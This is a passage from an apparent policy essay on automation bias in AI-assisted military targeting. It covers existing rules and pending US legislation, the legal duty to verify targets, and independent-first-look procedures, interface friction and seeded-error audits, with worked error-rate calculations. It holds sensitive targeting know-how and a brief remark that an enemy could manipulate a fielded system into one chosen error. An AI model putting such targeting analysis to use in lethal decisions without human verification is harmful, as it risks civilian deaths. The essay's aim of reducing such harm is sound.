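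Skilled people also make mistakes when their data is bad. Training might have led the reviewers of the Minab site to search public sources, but it could not have shown them the analyst's unlinked 2019 note. Training analysts to check the date of an entry helps only if the system records it.

Training has the least effect when it conflicts with orders. An analyst who has learned to reject doubtful flags will reject fewer of them if a superior counts targets per shift or demands a written reason for every rejection. Training may also teach the wrong lesson, as it did for Patriot crews who learned to trust their system. Yee-Kuang Heng, who writes about AI in decisions to go to war, argues that governments need to combine education with ways of challenging assumptions and with institutions that limit automation bias and the loss of skill. In the battalion, this could mean that when an analyst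 rejects ten flags in a row, the testers call to ask what was wrong with the flags, rather than an officer calling to ask why the target list is short.

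## Doctrine, rules and interface design that limit misuse

Training does little for an analyst whose orders leave no time to check a target or no authority to reject it. Rules can provide that time and authority if they cover the analyst's software and somebody enforces them.

### What existing rules require

The Political Declaration of 2023 asks states to train people who use or approve military AI "to mitigate the risk of automation bias". Kahn notes that a working draft from the UN talks on autonomous weapons also mentions this bias. The main American rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). In Britain, JSP 936, a Ministry of Defence policy on dependable AI issued in November 2024, puts the ministry's earlier ethical principles into practice.

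| Rule | Key requirement | Whom it binds | Does it cover software that draws up target lists? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration | Training on a system's limits and on automation bias | Nobody legally; it is a political promise | Yes |
| Directive 3000.09, 2023 text | "Appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | The US military, unless it grants a waiver | No |
| JSP 936 | Outputs "appropriately understood by relevant individuals" | The British ministry and armed forces | Yes |
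| UN working draft | Human control over autonomous weapons | Nobody, unless states turn it into a treaty and join it | No |

None of the four is a statute or a treaty. The directive and JSP 936 bind officers as internal policy, and the department that wrote each one can change it.

The directive's central phrase has no formal definition. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, American diplomats explained in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately vague because the right level of judgement depends on the setting. Operators do not have to control a weapon constantly, but they and the officers who authorise its use must follow the law of war, safety rules and military doctrine. The directive also calls for interfaces that are "readily understandable to trained operators". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026)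 notes that the directive does not ban autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised it for allowing waivers and for not applying to the CIA.

The directive may also have changed. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and required yearly reviews after that. The update was still pending in July, so the table describes the earlier text.

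Observers disagreed about the direction of the change. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, saw the memorandum as part of a more careful approach to advanced AI. DefenseScoop reported in *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) that it reversed several Biden-era oversight requirements. In a letter to Defense Secretary Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire, including friendly fire caused by targeting recommendations. Gallego also warned that an enemy could manipulate a hastily fielded system into causing an incident to get a host country to restrict American bases or overflights. An attacker could do this by causing one well-chosen error, without making the whole system useless.

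The UN talks have moved slowly. Governments met again in Geneva in March 2026 (Human Rights Watch, *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing*, 2026), and the expert group was due to report to a treaty review conference in November. The group works by consensus, and its members still disagreed about what counts as an autonomous weapon. Even if they agree on a treaty, it might not cover a chatbot that ranks targets for an officer to approve.

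For everyday users, a short order can matter more than any of these documents. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Enterprise Generative Artificial Intelligence Availability and Governance* (2026) makes everyone who uses GenAI.mil responsible for "critically evaluating and verifying any output" before official use, and accountable for the resulting product. The order sets no minimum check and gives Marines little help in finding errors. If a chatbot saves a Marine 20 minutes on a memo and checking every sentence takes 15, following the order in full saves only 5 minutes. A Marine who skips the check saves all 20 and will usually get away with it.

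### The duty to verify a target

The law of war applies whatever software a military uses. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to "do everything feasible to verify" that their targets are not civilian. "Feasible" generally means practically possible in the circumstances at the time, including military circumstances, and the law does not set a required probability that a target is military. The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified the protocol, but customary law, which binds all states, imposes a similar duty to verify. Brian Hudson's *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) adds that attackers must cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes clear that the target is not military.

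An officer who does not know a system's error rate may be unable to tell whether an alert is more likely to be right or wrong. Suppose one vehicle in ten in an area is a launcher, and the detector finds 90% of launchers. If it wrongly flags 5% of other vehicles, an alert is right 67% of the time. If it wrongly flags 45%, an alert is right 18% of the time. The alert is a reason to look at the vehicle, but it does not verify the target.

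The checks the officer must make next depend on the time available. An air defence crew facing an apparent missile may be able to make only one radio call. A staff planning a strike for next week can send a drone, search public sources and ask the testers for the false-alarm rate. If that rate does not exist, the staff can check a sample of local alerts. These steps are all feasible in the ordinary sense of the word, so it would be hard to argue that a staff that skipped them had done everything feasible.

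Verification also has to resolve the specific doubt about a target. Just Security describes an Israeli strike in southern Lebanon in November 2023 that hit a family's car after they had stopped to load supplies, killing a grandmother and three granddaughters. Nobody has shown that AI selected the car. But, as in the Barisha raid, correctly detecting a vehicle would not have shown who was inside, so even a very accurate detector cannot satisfy the duty to verify when the doubt is about the passengers.

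Courts generally judge commanders by the information reasonably available to them at the time, so a captain whose headquarters supplied no error rate might be excused for relying on a system that others had approved. The headquarters is much harder to excuse if it had months to measure the rate and did not. However, the verification duty applies to those who plan or decide on an attack, and it is debatable whether that includes officials who waived a test a year earlier. If it does not, each person may have acted reasonably on the information they had, even though the military as a whole never took the easy precaution of measuring the error rate.

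### Proposals before Congress

Some members of Congress want to extend the rules to the software that prepares an attack. The House version of the 2027 defence bill would make Directive 3000.09 cover AI systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on the use of force, including target development. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute calls this a "big change" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. He argues that traditional planning has built-in checks because it involves many people with different expertise, whereas an AI system's reasoning is almost impossible to follow. Bill Bender, a retired general, supports oversight but worries that Congress will be slow to loosen restrictions as the technology improves. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* would go further and treat the whole software chain that leads to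 a strike as a weapon system.

The Iran war is a reason for rules with a wider scope than the 2023 directive. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's chief AI officer said in a sworn declaration that a version of the chatbot Grok had contributed to work in Maven behind strikes on 2,000 targets in 96 hours. The directive does not cover a chatbot in that role.

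The more detailed Senate version would require commanders and operators to be able to supervise a system, intervene and stop it, and to be trained to question or override its output. It would also require tests in realistic conditions and a central record of failures. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) adds that the record would include near misses, and that systems would have to keep the data and logic behind each target selection. But the committee assigned the testing to the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, whose budget the Pentagon had proposed to cut by two-thirds. The bill also urges the military to "maximize uses" of these technologies.

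A separate bill by Senator Elissa Slotkin would ban the use of lethal autonomous weapons without appropriate human judgement. The defence secretary could waive the ban only if the weapon's error rate was no higher than that of trained human operators. This is a sensible minimum, but total errors would still grow with the number of targets.

According to Just Security, none of the Senate bills specifies how much time or information a reviewer needs, or what good training involves. Few would require the military to report cases in which people relied too much on a system. A central record could therefore list every software crash but omit an analyst's approval of 60 wrong flags, because the software worked as designed.

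The two chambers usually agree on a final defence bill in December or January, so any of these provisions could still change or be dropped. In November, *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) was still proposing questions for Pentagon officials about AI targeting.

### Working procedures

Without waiting for Congress, a headquarters can order an analyst to record what an image shows before seeing the software's label. This keeps the label from influencing the analyst's first look and shows where the two disagree. Suppose an analyst is right about 80% of images and the software about 90%, each image either shows a tank or does not, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will agree on 74 of 100 images, and 72 of those answers will be right. If a second analyst settles 90% of the other 26 correctly, about 95 of the 100 final answers will be right, compared with 90 if everyone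 had accepted the software's label.

Experiments support this procedure but also show drawbacks. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) gave 199 people advice from a simulated AI on making meals healthier. Some people had to decide before seeing the advice, wait for it or ask for it. These designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than adding explanations did, but people gave the most effective designs the worst ratings. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato and colleagues (2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who recorded an answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong, and less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion when they disagreed with it. The second look should be automatic, because people who have committed to an answer may not ask for one.

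The procedure makes every image take longer to review. Units also cannot use it where the software chooses which images people see, but they can still apply it to a random sample of images, which would at least show how often their analysts and software disagree.

The drawback of requiring a second, independent source before a strike is that the unit misses some real targets. In the battalion's winter forest, 40 of 100 alerts are correct. Suppose a thermal camera confirms 70% of the real tanks and 5% of the false alarms. That leaves 28 real tanks and 3 false alarms, so the share of correct targets rises from 40% to 90%, but the unit misses 12 real tanks. The share is also still below the 95% that the commander wanted for a strike. The evidence for this procedure comes mainly from accidents such as the loss of the British Tornado, where the crew's second check could fail for the same reason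 as the first. The target file should therefore name both sources and state what each one shows about the target's use.

Labels on AI-made content and old data are easy to add, but they have to be specific. A general disclaimer that is always shown tends to make people more cautious about everything, including what is correct. If a mark beside a sentence shows that a model wrote it and no document supports it, readers know which sentence to check. For data about a building, the useful date to show is when someone last confirmed what the building was used for. The date of the last database update can be misleading, because copying an entry into a new system may change that date without anyone checking the building.

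A rule can also depend on when an entry was last checked. If 1% of listed sites change their use each year, about 77 of 1,000 entries will be wrong after eight years without a check. If analysts confirm every entry once a year, no more than about 10 will be wrong at any time. At an hour per entry, this takes 1,000 hours a year, or roughly half of one analyst's working time. The software could automatically leave off new target lists any entry that missed its check. The commander would lose some valid targets until somebody confirmed them.

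Orders can cover the five situations that call for restrictions by setting written limits on tasks and conditions. These limits work best when they account for how a situation may change. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of a drone swarm sent to attack a particular formation of enemy tanks. The tanks scatter before the swarm arrives, and the directive does not make clear whether it may hunt them one by one. An order can settle this in advance by specifying the area, when permission ends, and what the swarm must do if the formation breaks up.

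Written limits on a system's use tend to weaken when the system appears to be succeeding, as the Army's early guidance against using Patriot's automatic mode did after the Gulf War. Doctrine should therefore explain each limit and state what evidence would justify lifting it. Building a limit into the software makes it harder to ignore, but may leave a unit unable to use the system in an unforeseen emergency.

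Someone also needs the authority to suspend the system and a rule for when to do so. Suppose 20% of a detector's alerts were wrong in testing. The battalion checks 20 alerts in each new area and suspends the detector if 8 or more are wrong. If the detector still performs as it did in the test, the battalion will suspend it unnecessarily about 3% of the time. If 60% of its alerts are now wrong, as in the winter forest, the battalion will suspend it about 98% of the time. Setting the threshold beforehand means the officer doesn't have to argue about whether a run of wrong alerts was just bad luck. The drawback is that the battalion misses whatever the detector would have found while it was suspended.

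Hudson wants Congress to impose such a rule for cases of grave civilian harm. Credible evidence of harm would lead to a temporary suspension of the system in comparable missions, an independent review and a public explanation. The model is the "error budget" in software engineering, under which a company stops releasing new features once failures exceed an agreed level. Hudson also cites Red Cross advice to retest or suspend AI systems when doubts arise about their reliability. An enemy might fake evidence of harm to get a useful system switched off, so the rule's value would depend heavily on who judges the evidence and how quickly. Suspending the software would also not correct an old database, and the danger would remain if planners kept using the same entries by hand.

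Finally, error reports have to reach every unit that uses the system. Kahn and colleagues recall the British Post Office scandal, in which faulty accounting software led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 people who ran local post offices. Managers found it easier to believe in hundreds of thefts than in a software fault. Theft might well explain missing money at one branch, but the same problem at hundreds of branches should have made them doubt the software they all used. Similarly, if each of 50 battalions sees one water tanker labelled as a launcher, each may put it down to chance, while an office that received all 50 reports would see the pattern.

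The Gettysburg's identification fault also affected other ships, which suggests that a shared warning could be valuable. The main obstacles to sharing warnings are secrecy and fear of blame. Reports can describe the error without giving the location or target, and a commander can promise not to punish honest mistakes that people report promptly.

### Interface design

Interface design can make these procedures easier or harder to follow. Kahn and colleagues compared Airbus and Boeing cockpits and concluded that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained pilots, and that no single design philosophy is always best. They recommend keeping designs consistent, especially in systems that will receive upgrades, and clearly explaining any departure to existing users. In a targeting system, for example, an update that analysts barely notice should not change the meaning of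 a red symbol from "possible launcher" to "confirmed launcher".

Showing uncertainty helps if the numbers are right. In the income experiment by Behzad and colleagues, confidence scores for individual cases improved decisions, but misleadingly high scores led people to follow more wrong recommendations. A screen could replace "90%" with "72 of the last 100 alerts with this score were right", and add the place and date of that count. If nobody has checked alerts in the current area, the screen should show no percentage. Some officers will find this frustrating, but showing nothing is more accurate than showing a figure from another country. The main drawback is that somebody has to keep the counts up to date.

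Evidence, such as the original image, its date or the passage behind a chatbot's sentence, exists independently of the model's conclusion, whereas an explanation is usually another output of the same software and can be wrong in a way that supports the wrong answer. Bansal and colleagues (2021) found in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation whether or not it was correct. Their tasks included questions from the law school entrance test, and Cohen and colleagues later found that explanations helped a great deal on that type of task.

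The two results are compatible. In Bansal's study the people and the AI were about equally accurate, whereas Cohen's participants did badly when they saw only the AI's answers and so had more to gain from a written argument. Neither experiment tested soldiers. A military should therefore test explanations with its own analysts before adding them to a screen, and count how many wrong outputs the analysts accept with and without them. Asking analysts whether they like the explanations would be a poor test, because they may also like a persuasive explanation of a wrong answer.

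An interface can also add *friction*, a step that slows people down before they act. It might hide the "approve" button until the reviewer has opened the latest image, or ask the reviewer to type what the building is used for. Typing is better than ticking a box because the reviewer has to come up with an answer. Reviewers should also have to give equally detailed reasons for approving and rejecting a target, so that the friction does not favour approval.

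Tesla's driver-assistance software shows the limits of this approach. Kahn and colleagues report that the driver in the first fatal American crash involving Autopilot had been watching a film and ignored several alerts. In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million cars for a software update that made alerts more prominent and could suspend the steering function if a driver was repeatedly inattentive. Drivers could easily ignore the instructions and even some of the safety features, and the US road safety regulator opened a new investigation within months. An alert that drivers can dismiss out of habit soon stops making them pause. Suspending the function is a stronger measure because the driver loses the use of it, but a military can hardly lock out a missile crew during an attack.

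Friction also takes time from other checks. A compulsory 30-second pause for each of 1,000 targets uses 500 minutes, which would be enough to review each of the 50 most doubtful targets for 10 minutes. Choosing those 50 is difficult, because a system that selects them by its own confidence score will leave out its most confident mistakes, so a few randomly chosen targets should also get the longer review.

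### When checks become a ritual

All of these measures face the objection that people under pressure will complete the steps without thinking. A reviewer can type "missile store" without looking, record a careless first judgement or name a second source that merely repeats the first. The commander will then have completed forms to support a false sense of safety. Following procedures does not guarantee safety, since the Patriot crews of 2003 had also followed theirs.

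A military can measure whether its checks work by planting errors for reviewers to catch, as in the certification of the battalion's analysts. Airport security has long used software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of luggage and then notifies the screener that the image was a test. Auditors could similarly give a targeting staff old files on sites that have since become schools or clinics, and record how many the reviewers reject.

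The results can also indicate how many real errors get through. Suppose auditors seed 5 such files a day among 340 real targets. After two weeks, the reviewers have caught 28 of the 70 seeded files, or 40%. In the same period they have rejected 12 real targets that turned out to be civilian. If the real errors were as hard to spot as the seeded ones, then

real errors ≈ 12 / 0.40 = 30

so about 18 were missed. Allowing for luck in the 70 seeded files, the number missed is probably between 11 and 31. If the seeded files were easier to spot than the real errors, the true number would be higher. The audit adds only about 1.5% to the reviewers' workload.

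Audits can also become a formality. Reviewers may learn to recognise the planted files by their format or warn each other about them, and a commander who dislikes the results can cancel the programme when operations are busiest and it is most needed. An outside team should therefore choose the files and report the catch rate to someone who is not judged by the number of strikes.

Reviewers are not to blame for a low catch rate if they have too many targets to check. Suppose they catch 80% of seeded errors at 100 targets a day and 40% at 340, and 1% of real targets are wrong. At 100 targets a day, about one wrong target gets through every five days. At 340, about two get through every day, so the commander makes about ten times as many mistakes while striking 3.4 times as many targets.
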